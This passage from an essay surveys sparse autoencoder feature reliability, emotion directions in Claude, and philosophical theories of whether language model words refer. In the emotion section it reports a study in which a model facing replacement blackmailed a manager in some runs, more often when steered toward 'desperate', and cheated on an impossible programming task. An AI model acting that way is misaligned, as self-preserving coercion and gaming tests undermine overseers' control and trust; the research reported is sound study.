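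Together, though, the unstable features covered much the same region of the model's activity in every autoencoder, so they weren't just noise. Two surveyors can describe the same field with different grids, one running north and east and the other north-east and south-east. Both grids can be right, but a claim about what "the second axis" means applies to only one of them. Gerasimov and colleagues think something like this often explains why individual features fail to reappear.

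There is also some evidence that autoencoders can recover real features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, built toy networks from 64 known features and trained them in pairs from different starting weights. The two networks in each pair spread the same features over their units in different ways. In pairs with 16 or 32 units, the autoencoders' features matched across the two networks much better than the units did, though not in pairs with 8 units. Image networks gave similar results in their deeper layers. But the toy networks were built to have definite features, and the question here is whether language models have them at all.

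Another reason for caution is that autoencoders trained on language models with random weights can still produce features with plausible labels, as Heap and colleagues found (cited by Gerasimov and colleagues). Those models have learned nothing, so the features presumably reflect patterns in the text.

Together, the studies support treating an autoencoder as one useful way of dividing up a model's activity, as Paulo and Belrose also conclude. It would be sensible to train several more autoencoders and check whether a feature reappears before asking whether it means "horse" or "horse or cow at night". If it doesn't reappear, the model's supposed mistake about the cow may depend on how one autoencoder divided up that activity.

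### How many labels are spurious

With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will correlate with any property by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, estimates how many, using a statistical method that gives every feature a fake twin:

1. Record the 512 most active of 32,768 features in a small model, Pythia-70M, while it reads 4,096 sentences from film reviews.
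2. Generate a fake version of each feature. The fakes are correlated with one another in the same way as the real features, but they contain no extra information about whether a review is positive.
3. Train a classifier to predict the sentiment from the real and fake features together.
4. Score each feature by W = |weight of the real feature| − |weight of the fake|, and keep those above a threshold.

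The fakes show how large a weight can be by chance, so the threshold can be set to keep the expected share of false discoveries to 10%. This left 129 features (25%), of which no more than about 13 should be false discoveries. The 10% limit is approximate because the method assumed that the features follow a bell-shaped distribution, but sparse features are usually zero.

Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but failing this test doesn't show that a feature is unreal. A feature for legal citations would fail it because legal citations have nothing to do with whether someone liked a film. The test is a good check on the label "positive sentiment", but it can't show that the model uses the features that passed, since it measures only how well they predict the sentiment.

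### Steering one concept and disturbing others

If a feature means one thing, turning it up should change only that thing. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with generated sentences that varied in voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment and subject area. The autoencoders did well on the usual correlational measures. Most features responded to only one concept, though each concept was typically spread over about ten features.

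The researchers then took the feature that correlated best with each concept, set it to five times its maximum, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure what changed. Their score for selectivity is

|change in the target| / Σ |change in each value of the other concepts|.

Autoencoders of the older type averaged between 0.25 and 0.31, and those that keep a fixed number of features averaged between 0.45 and 0.84. A score below 1 means that the other concepts together changed more than the target did, but the target can still have changed more than any one of them. For example, if the target changes by 3 and eight other values change by 1 each, the score is 3/8, or about 0.38. A few features scored much higher, up to 1.29.

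So a feature that correlates with only one concept may still affect several when a researcher turns it up. Mueller and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Arad and colleagues, which found that the features that detect a concept in a text are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. The bridge feature is an unusually good case because it does both. A label based only on a feature's most activating texts describes what activates the feature, but often not how it affects the output.

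The bridge experiment set the feature to ten times its highest recorded value, far outside the range in which the model normally works. It shows that the feature can make the model talk about the bridge, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature contributes at ordinary strength.

### Emotion features and whose emotion they track

Labels such as "desperate" or "sad" are harder to interpret than "Golden Gate Bridge". A state labelled "sad" might track words for sadness, the sadness of a character in the text, or a condition of the model itself.

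Recent studies have used different tests for what counts as an emotion feature, so the same label covers three different jobs, which are detecting an emotion, judging it and expressing it. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) selects 310 features that are active for emotional passages and almost inactive for neutral ones. A passage about grief also activates features for memory and physical heaviness, so this test picks up whatever tends to accompany emotion in writing. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) looks for features that cause a model's judgement of which emotion a text contains, and finds 251 per model on average. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) reports that such features can predict people's emotional ratings in several languages and steer the emotional tone of a model's answers.

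Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, made the most direct attempt to separate the candidates. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the model's activity over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average for all emotions. This gave them one direction per emotion without an autoencoder.

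To separate the effect of words from that of situations, they gave the model a cheerful message from someone who had taken a painkiller and felt great, and changed only the dose. When the dose rose from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the direction for "terrified" became more active in the later layers. The message contained no words expressing fear, so those layers were tracking something about the situation. Early layers followed the words more closely, and responded in much the same way whether the text described someone as "feeling" an emotion or "not feeling" it.

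The painkiller case also shows that the label doesn't settle what the state represents. The person who wrote the message wasn't terrified, so the same activity is wrong if it represents the writer's emotion, but right if it represents how alarming the situation is or the concern that a good reply should show.

The researchers also tested whose emotion the directions follow. Activity just before the model's reply predicted the emotional tone of that reply well (a correlation of 0.87), but was only weakly related to activity at the end of the user's message (0.11). The model had one set of directions for the emotions of whoever was speaking and another for those of the other person in the conversation. Both sets stayed much the same when the researchers replaced the user and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2", so neither set was specific to the assistant.

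The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state, present even when a character wasn't expressing it. They trained a probe on conversations in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else. It identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of test cases, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so the researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training examples. They don't rule out a lasting state in a form their method would miss.

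These results favour reading the directions as "the emotion relevant to what the current speaker says next" rather than as a lasting condition of the model. But the directions also affect what the model does. In one test, an earlier version of the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and had found out about a manager's affair. It used blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" direction raised this to 72%, and adding the same amount of "calm" lowered it to 0%. In a programming task that it couldn't complete honestly, the model cheated 30% of the time without steering and every time with the "desperate" direction added, though the text it then wrote showed no clear sign of emotion.

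Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions" and say that they don't imply any experience. One could describe the steered model as representing its character as desperate, or as being in a condition that works somewhat like desperation. A novelist can represent a character as desperate without acting on the character's decisions. But when a model plays the assistant, the character's decisions are the system's decisions, so both descriptions predict the same blackmail.

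## Names and kind words: from human speakers to language model output

When researchers amplified its Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Whether the words "Golden Gate Bridge" in Claude's output denote the bridge is a separate question from what the feature represents. The answer depends on how words come to denote things, which philosophers have studied mostly in human speakers.

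### A name and its history

For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers thought that a name denotes whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. For example, speakers might associate "Aristotle" with "the teacher of Alexander the Great". On this view, a speaker can use a name only if they know something that is true of its bearer and of nobody else.

Mandelkern and Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) describes a speaker, Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads, in a single sentence, that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. He texts this to a friend. Kurt Gödel actually proved it, so the only description Luke has for Peano fits Gödel. Luke's message is still about Peano, and it is false. If descriptions fixed denotation, his "Peano" would denote Gödel and the message would be true.

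Saul Kripke, whose work inspired the example, argued in 1970 that what matters is the history of the name. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, sets out the theory roughly as follows:

1. Someone introduces the name, either by pointing at its bearer or by giving a description that picks the bearer out.
2. Other people hear the name and use it in turn, which forms a chain of speakers.
3. Each new speaker, on learning the name, intends to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for.

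A person who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet the third condition, so that person's "Napoleon" denotes the aardvark. Luke meets all three conditions. His use of "Peano" goes back through the writer of the sentence to people who knew Peano, and Luke doesn't need to be able to recognise Peano himself.

The link from Peano to Luke is causal, but Luke's use of the name doesn't track Peano. A frog's cell fires more often when a fly is there, whereas Luke would have written "Peano" wherever Peano was, and whether or not Peano had proved anything.

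### Water and Madagascar

Hilary Putnam extended this approach to words for kinds of thing. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is another compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. Suppose it is 1750 and nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. A speaker on Earth and her twin have the same beliefs about what they call "water", but her word denotes H2O and her twin's denotes XYZ. If she travelled to Twin Earth and called a glass of XYZ "water", she would be wrong, even though nobody at the time could detect the mistake.

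What a word denotes depends on other speakers as well as on the speaker's surroundings. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his "elm" still denoted elms because he was willing to defer to people who could.

A word's denotation can also change without anyone intending it. In 1973 Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar", or an earlier form of it, had named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied the name to the island. He meant to use it as his informants did, so by the three conditions above it should still denote part of the mainland, but it now denotes the island.

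Kripke responded that people now use the name for the island so widely that this use overrides its older history. Evans instead changed the theory so that a name denotes the dominant source of the information speakers associate with it, even if that information is false. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) retells another of his examples, in which a youth nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his village. Many years later a stranger settles there, and the older villagers take him for Turnip. At first their information comes mainly from the youth, so the name still denotes him and they are mistaken in using it for the stranger. As they get to know the stranger, he becomes the main source, and eventually "Turnip" denotes him.

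Evans didn't think we could find the dominant source by counting pieces of information, because some matter more than others. He gave no exact measure, so there may be years in which nothing settles who "Turnip" denotes.

### What pointing leaves open

Even if we know exactly when and where someone introduced a word, we may not know what they meant it to name. Anyone who points at a rabbit, for example, also points at a mammal, an animal, an ear and some fur.

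W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since the two always appear together. The linguist could point at the rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai. A yes seems to favour "rabbit", because an ear and a foot are different parts. But to ask this, the linguist first has to translate the local word for "same". If that word means "belonging to the same rabbit", a yes fits "rabbit part" just as well.

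Quine had a more general argument too, which works for names. In this simplified version, Ann is tall and Bo and Cy are not.

| | Ordinary reading | Shifted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann" denotes | Ann | Bo |
| "Bo" denotes | Bo | Cy |
| "Cy" denotes | Cy | Ann |
| "Is tall" applies to | Ann | Bo |

"Ann is tall" is true on both readings, and "Bo is tall" and "Cy is tall" are false on both. The same method works for any language. Let f pair each object with a different one, without using any object twice. If a name denoted x, let it now denote f(x), and if a predicate applied to x, let it now apply to f(x). Every sentence keeps its truth value, so we couldn't work out which reading is right even from a complete list of the true sentences. Quine concluded that nothing fixes a single scheme of denotation, and called this the *inscrutability of reference*.

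On Kripke's theory, the name "Ann" denotes Ann and not Bo because Ann's parents gave it to her. Putnam objected that we could also reinterpret "gave" and "cause" so that the causal theory's own sentences come out true on the wrong scheme. David Lewis replied that the theory requires a word to denote what actually stands in the right causal relation to it, not merely that the theory's sentences come out true on some reading. This seems right, and it rules out Bo, but it doesn't rule out the rabbit's ear, which was present at the naming along with the rabbit.

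Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as", because the question is whether the speaker named the thing *as* a rabbit, as an animal or as something else. Three replies are common, and speakers could use them together.

**The speaker's own description.** Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny suggested that the person who introduces a word has some general category in mind, such as "animal", which rules out ears and fur as what the word denotes. But this brings back part of the description theory, including its problem with mistaken descriptions. Sailors who introduced a word for whales while thinking of them as fish presumably still named whales. And if the category "animal" helps fix what the new word denotes, something has to fix what "animal" denotes.

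Lewis held that some candidates are better suited to being denoted because they are more natural, meaning that they correspond to real divisions in the world. "Rabbit", for example, is more natural than "rabbit seen before 2050 or teapot seen afterwards". Martínez's argument that a frog represents a biological kind relies on a similar idea. But rabbits, mammals and animals are all real biological groups, so naturalness doesn't determine which of them somebody named. It can also give the wrong result. Putnam noted that people apply "jade" to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and the word covers both although either one alone would be the more natural kind.

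People go on to apply "rabbit" to many rabbits and refuse to apply it to foxes. These later uses rule out "mammal" as the meaning, and because of them a single unlucky pointing doesn't matter much. They don't rule out "undetached rabbit part", since every later rabbit also has parts.

Together, these replies leave little practical doubt about what "rabbit" refers to. They are less helpful with words that people introduced before anyone knew there was more than one thing they might refer to.

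### Newton's "mass"

Hartry Field's example from 1973 is a word of this sort. Modern physics has two quantities that Isaac Newton didn't distinguish. *Rest mass*, m, stays the same however fast a body moves. *Relativistic mass* increases with speed v and equals

m / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. For a one-kilogram body moving at 30 kilometres a second, about as fast as the Earth goes round the Sun, the two differ by roughly five millionths of a gram. Newton had no way of noticing this, and nothing he did or said picks out one quantity over the other.

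Field rejected the idea that Newton's word "mass" denoted nothing, since much of what Newton wrote about mass was true. He proposed that the word *partially denoted* both quantities. A sentence containing it is true if it is true whichever quantity we take "mass" to denote, false if it is false either way, and otherwise neither true nor false.

| Sentence | Relativistic mass | Rest mass | Result |
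|---|---|---|---|
| At the same speed, giving a body the same acceleration takes more force if it has more mass | True | True | True |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | True | False | Neither |
| A body's mass doesn't depend on its speed | False | True | Neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass doesn't depend on speed | False | False | False |

The last row shows the proposal's main strength. Newton believed both halves of that sentence, and Field's method lets us say he was wrong to believe them together without deciding which half was the mistake.

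Like Bergman's acceptance of several contents for a bacterium, this approach tolerates indeterminacy while keeping a standard of error. It would also suit "Turnip" during the years of transition, when some remarks would be true of both men and others of only one. It works less well for "rabbit". If "rabbit" partially denoted rabbit parts, "There is exactly one rabbit in the hutch" would be neither true nor false unless the reading of "one" also changed.

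### Ants, Luke and a language model

Putnam imagined an ant that crawls across the sand and happens to leave a recognisable picture of Winston Churchill. In Mandelkern and Linzen's version, some ants arrange themselves in the shape of the sentence about Peano. The ants have said nothing about him, although the shapes match Luke's message exactly. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model that prints the sentence is more like the ants or more like Luke.

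A natural argument that the model is like the ants is the symbol grounding problem, since the model has only received strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the symbols in its training text have a history, because people wrote "Peano" there to denote Peano. Luke had no access to that history either, beyond one misleading sentence, but he could still refer to Peano.

They also describe Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with a text screen that responds to his brain activity. If he learned to hold ordinary conversations through it, most people would accept that his "Peano" denoted Peano. The case is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is human, so we naturally assume that he means something by what he writes, and sceptics deny that language models mean anything by what they write.

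The main dispute is over Kripke's third condition, the intention to use a name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen think that only a minimal intention could be necessary, the kind a child has before it can talk about words or communities. They leave open whether language models have even that.

Koch assumes that language models don't intend to follow earlier use of a name, and argues that this makes no difference to what their words denote. Kripke required the intention to exclude cases like that of a speaker who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" and so stops following earlier use. People need the intention because they can choose whether to do so. A language model can't choose, and its developers built it to use words as its training texts do, so its design provides the continuity that an intention provides in people. Once that continuity is in place, Koch thinks, it is enough that nothing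 makes the user of a name depart from earlier use, since even people rarely form an intention about a name each time they say it. He leaves open whether the model itself refers to anyone, as a speaker does.

Green (2025) calls this strategy needlessly controversial in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)*. One of his objections is that people don't seem to learn words by placing them in a mathematical space according to how often they occur together. Koch answers in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that he meant only that models continue the same practice, not that they use the same mechanism.

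Green prefers a simpler test, under which word-like patterns count as words if the process that produced them was sensitive to grammar. Dust that settles in the shape of a sentence fails this test, while a language model's output passes. Koch objects that a fluent speaker who coughs and happens to make the sound "go" hasn't used the word "go", because the speaker didn't intend to. This objection is strange coming from Koch, because Green could use Koch's own argument to reply that a model's design takes the place of this intention too.

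### What the designers meant

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees that the names in a chatbot's answers refer but rejects Koch's explanation of why they do. Training uses people's posts as data about which words follow which. Someone could count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books while ignoring what the philosophers meant, and Wheeler thinks training is like this. If so, the model isn't another link in the human chain.

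According to Wheeler, ChatGPT's words get their reference from its designers' intentions. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth, although it intends nothing, because someone designed it to show the temperature. Similarly, ChatGPT's designers meant it to give true and relevant answers. An exact copy of ChatGPT that came about by accident would print the same sentences, but they wouldn't be true or false.

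Part of Wheeler's evidence is ChatGPT's description of how it works. This is weak support, since the model can only repeat or recombine what people have published about such systems, a limit its reply to Wheeler also included. The comparison with the thermostat has a problem too, because the thermostat's makers decided what its display would stand for, whereas a chatbot's designers have never thought about most of the names it prints. At most, they intended it to use names as people do. If so, what a name denotes in the chatbot's answer still depends on what people use that name for, and the disagreement with Koch is mostly about whether to call this dependence a chain.

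### The case against meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that no such substitute for intention is good enough. Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone around her can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to mean that, but most people would still judge what she said to be false. So her intention decided which of the two words "bat" she used, even though her listeners had good reason to understand her differently.

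Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that intentions are needed for all words, not only ambiguous ones, because marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves and could belong to any number of possible languages. "Boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but not in Canada, so something about the speaker has to determine which conventions she is following. An ordinary speaker's intention needn't be a conscious thought. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal explains why she said "bat".

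They give several reasons for thinking that language models have nothing like this:

- A model first breaks text into tokens, and these often don't match the units that carry meaning.
- The same letters get the same code number whether the text is about animals or cricket.
- The same type of network can learn from proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its code numbers indicates that they stand for words.
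- Training rewards the model only for predicting tokens.

The point about code numbers is true of what goes into the model, but not of what happens next. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* explains how the layers of a transformer replace each word's starting list of numbers with a weighted sum,

new list = Σ wᵢ vᵢ,

where the vᵢ come from the words in the text and the weights wᵢ depend on how strongly each of them matches the word in question. After a mention of caves, the list for "bat" will therefore differ from the list it gets after a mention of wickets. If the first of these makes the model go on to write about wings, the model has an internal difference between the two words that explains its output.

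That resembles what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita, though it isn't yet an intention, and the model's state may only be a summary of text, whereas Sita's is a concept of an animal. Their argument therefore depends on what the inner states of language models represent, and the evidence from maps and probes doesn't settle this.

The objection about "Muhammad" challenges Evans's idea that a name denotes the dominant source of the information associated with it. Millions of people have this name, and the model starts with one code for all of them. If the main source of the information associated with that code is the boxer Muhammad Ali, then the name should denote him even when the model is telling some other Muhammad his credit score. This counts against applying Evans's idea to a name across all of a model's training. A defender could instead apply it to each conversation, where the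 information about this Muhammad came from his own bank records. The name also denotes different men on different occasions when a human bank clerk uses it.

Another of their arguments concerns English*, an imaginary language with the grammar of English but completely different meanings. A model trained on English* text could end up with the same weights as one trained on English. They use this against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who compare a language model's output to a photocopy, which keeps the meaning of the original even though the copier intends nothing. The argument shows that meaning affects the weights only through the patterns in the text, but externalists, who think that denotation depends partly on facts outside the speaker, would expect that. The two models would print the same words with different denotations, as the two planets' speakers do with "water".

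Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that readers of a chatbot's text pretend a competent speaker wrote it, and that the meaning they find in it is *ersatz*. If someone asks a chatbot which mammals can fly and it mentions bats, readers take "bats" to mean the animal, not the sports equipment, because that makes the answer useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't deny that people learn things from chatbots.

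Both sides expect readers to interpret the text in the same way and learn the same facts, so it is hard to name an observation that would distinguish this pretence from real meaning. But Koch would say that a reader who took "bat" to mean the cricket bat had misunderstood the answer, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye say the reader had not. Most readers would probably agree with Koch, though that may only show how natural the pretence is.

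If a model's words refer through a chain of human speakers, they inherit any indeterminacy in what those speakers' words refer to. In the output of a model trained only on physics from Newton's time, "mass" would have the same partial denotation as it had for Newton. Mandelkern and Linzen add that a model learns from many communities at once, which might make what its words refer to less determinate than for any one speaker.

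### Training as a naming

Cappelen and Dever want a theory for AI systems in general, including those that output only a number. They think Kripke's and Evans's theories are broadly right but rely on things particular to humans, such as pointing and intending. They therefore look for something in a machine's history that plays the same part.

Cappelen and Dever's example is SmartCredit, an invented system that decides whether people are a high risk for a loan. Its programmers train it on old cases they have labelled "high risk" or "low risk", and score its answers against the labels. They propose that this process *anchors* SmartCredit's output to the property of being high risk, much as a naming ceremony connects a name with a baby.

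The proposal faces the qua problem. Suppose the programmer mistakenly labels three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, "high risk". The training cases then fit "high risk, or one of A, B and C" better than "high risk". We could appeal to what the programmer meant by the labels, but Cappelen and Dever hoped to avoid relying on that kind of intention in the machine.

Even the choice of score might matter. Suppose SmartCredit gives someone who really is a high risk a probability of only 1%, or only 0.1%, of being one. Two standard scores penalise these errors as follows:

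| Probability given | Brier score | Log-loss score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.960 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 1.996 | 3 |

The Brier score, which squares the errors, penalizes the two errors almost equally. The log-loss score, which uses logarithms, penalizes the second 50% more. If SmartCredit is often badly wrong about people who speculate in bitcoin, a theory based on one score could imply that its output means "high risk", while a theory based on the other could imply that it means "bitcoin speculator, or high risk".

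Cappelen and Dever choose whichever of these theories would give the system's users the most knowledge. The result can depend on how many bitcoin speculators there are and whether the bank lends to them. A change in the bank's lending policy could therefore change what the output means, even if the system and its training stayed the same. They accept that content depends on our interests in this way. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye use almost the same rule to choose a useful pretence, and they reasonably ask why following it should reveal what the output really means.

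### Inner and outer causes together

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts this debate by two kinds of meaning. *Inferential* semantics concerns relations between words, such as the fact that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. *Referential* semantics concerns what words stand for. Some writers grant language models only inferential semantics, and Søgaard includes Baggio and Murphy, who replied to Mandelkern and Linzen, in this group. Others also grant them reference, and trace it either to structures inside the model or to the model's place in a chain of human language use, while Søgaard argues for both sources.

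The argument for inner causes is that models of different languages arrange their words so similarly that researchers can match the arrangements to get a bilingual dictionary without any sample translations. Søgaard thinks this would be impossible if models had learned only how words relate to one another. But the match, like the agreement between text and image models, could arise simply because speakers of both languages talk about the same world. Søgaard claims only a weak kind of reference here, to other representations of the world such as images.

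To Søgaard, counting only external causes seems too generous. Two models could learn from the same texts and both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one relying on "slams" and the other on "Benny". A third might learn only that capital letters tend to follow full stops. All three would have the same place in the human chain, but they clearly wouldn't understand language equally well.

This is a good objection to a theory of understanding, but Mandelkern and Linzen's theory is about what words refer to, and Luke shows that a word can refer when its user understands very little. The third model is still a problem for Mandelkern and Linzen, since it would print "Peano" only by chance. Koch can exclude it, because a model that prints names at random isn't continuing anyone's use of them.

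Søgaard also argues against the view that only chatbots trained on human feedback can refer. On that view, if the feedback happened to change nothing, the chatbot's words would refer but those of an identical model trained without feedback would not. This is the puzzle of the two programmers and their identical game agents. Søgaard's own position doesn't entirely avoid the puzzle, because on that position causes outside the model determine what some words denote, and those causes can differ between identical models.

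The proposal's most useful claim is that colour words get their denotation mainly from structure inside the model, while names get theirs mainly from the chain. Structure alone would be a poor guide to what names denote because, as in the description theory, it selects whatever best fits the model's information. A model that had learned only Luke's sentence would therefore denote Gödel. Structure works better for colour words, since red, orange and yellow have a rich pattern of similarities that a model can reproduce.

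### Words without tracking, and tracking without words

Suppose a park has 60 elms and 40 beeches, and a visitor who can't tell them apart calls half of each "elm". The visitor says "elm" 50 times, 30 times for elms and 20 times for beeches. A tree the visitor calls "elm" has a 60% chance of being one, the same as any tree in the park. By the simplest definition of tracking, the visitor's use of "elm" doesn't track elms. But it still denotes elms, which is why the 20 uses for beeches are mistakes.

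By contrast, Othello-GPT's activity tracks whether each disc belongs to the player about to move, but the model has no word for "mine" or "yours" because its vocabulary contains only the names of 60 squares.

A system can track one thing and denote another. Cappelen and Dever imagine a detector whose light blinks at photographs of stop signs. The detector may actually respond to a pattern in the pixels so complicated that no human language has a word for it, and a few bits of coloured tape on a sign might be enough to disrupt that pattern. If training anchored the blink to stop signs, then a blink at anything else is an error, even if the network detected its pattern correctly.

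Similarly, when a chatbot writes "elm", the word may denote elms because of how people have used it, whether or not anything inside the model distinguishes elms from beeches. A researcher would have to test the model to find out whether anything does, because this can't be learned from the history of the word.
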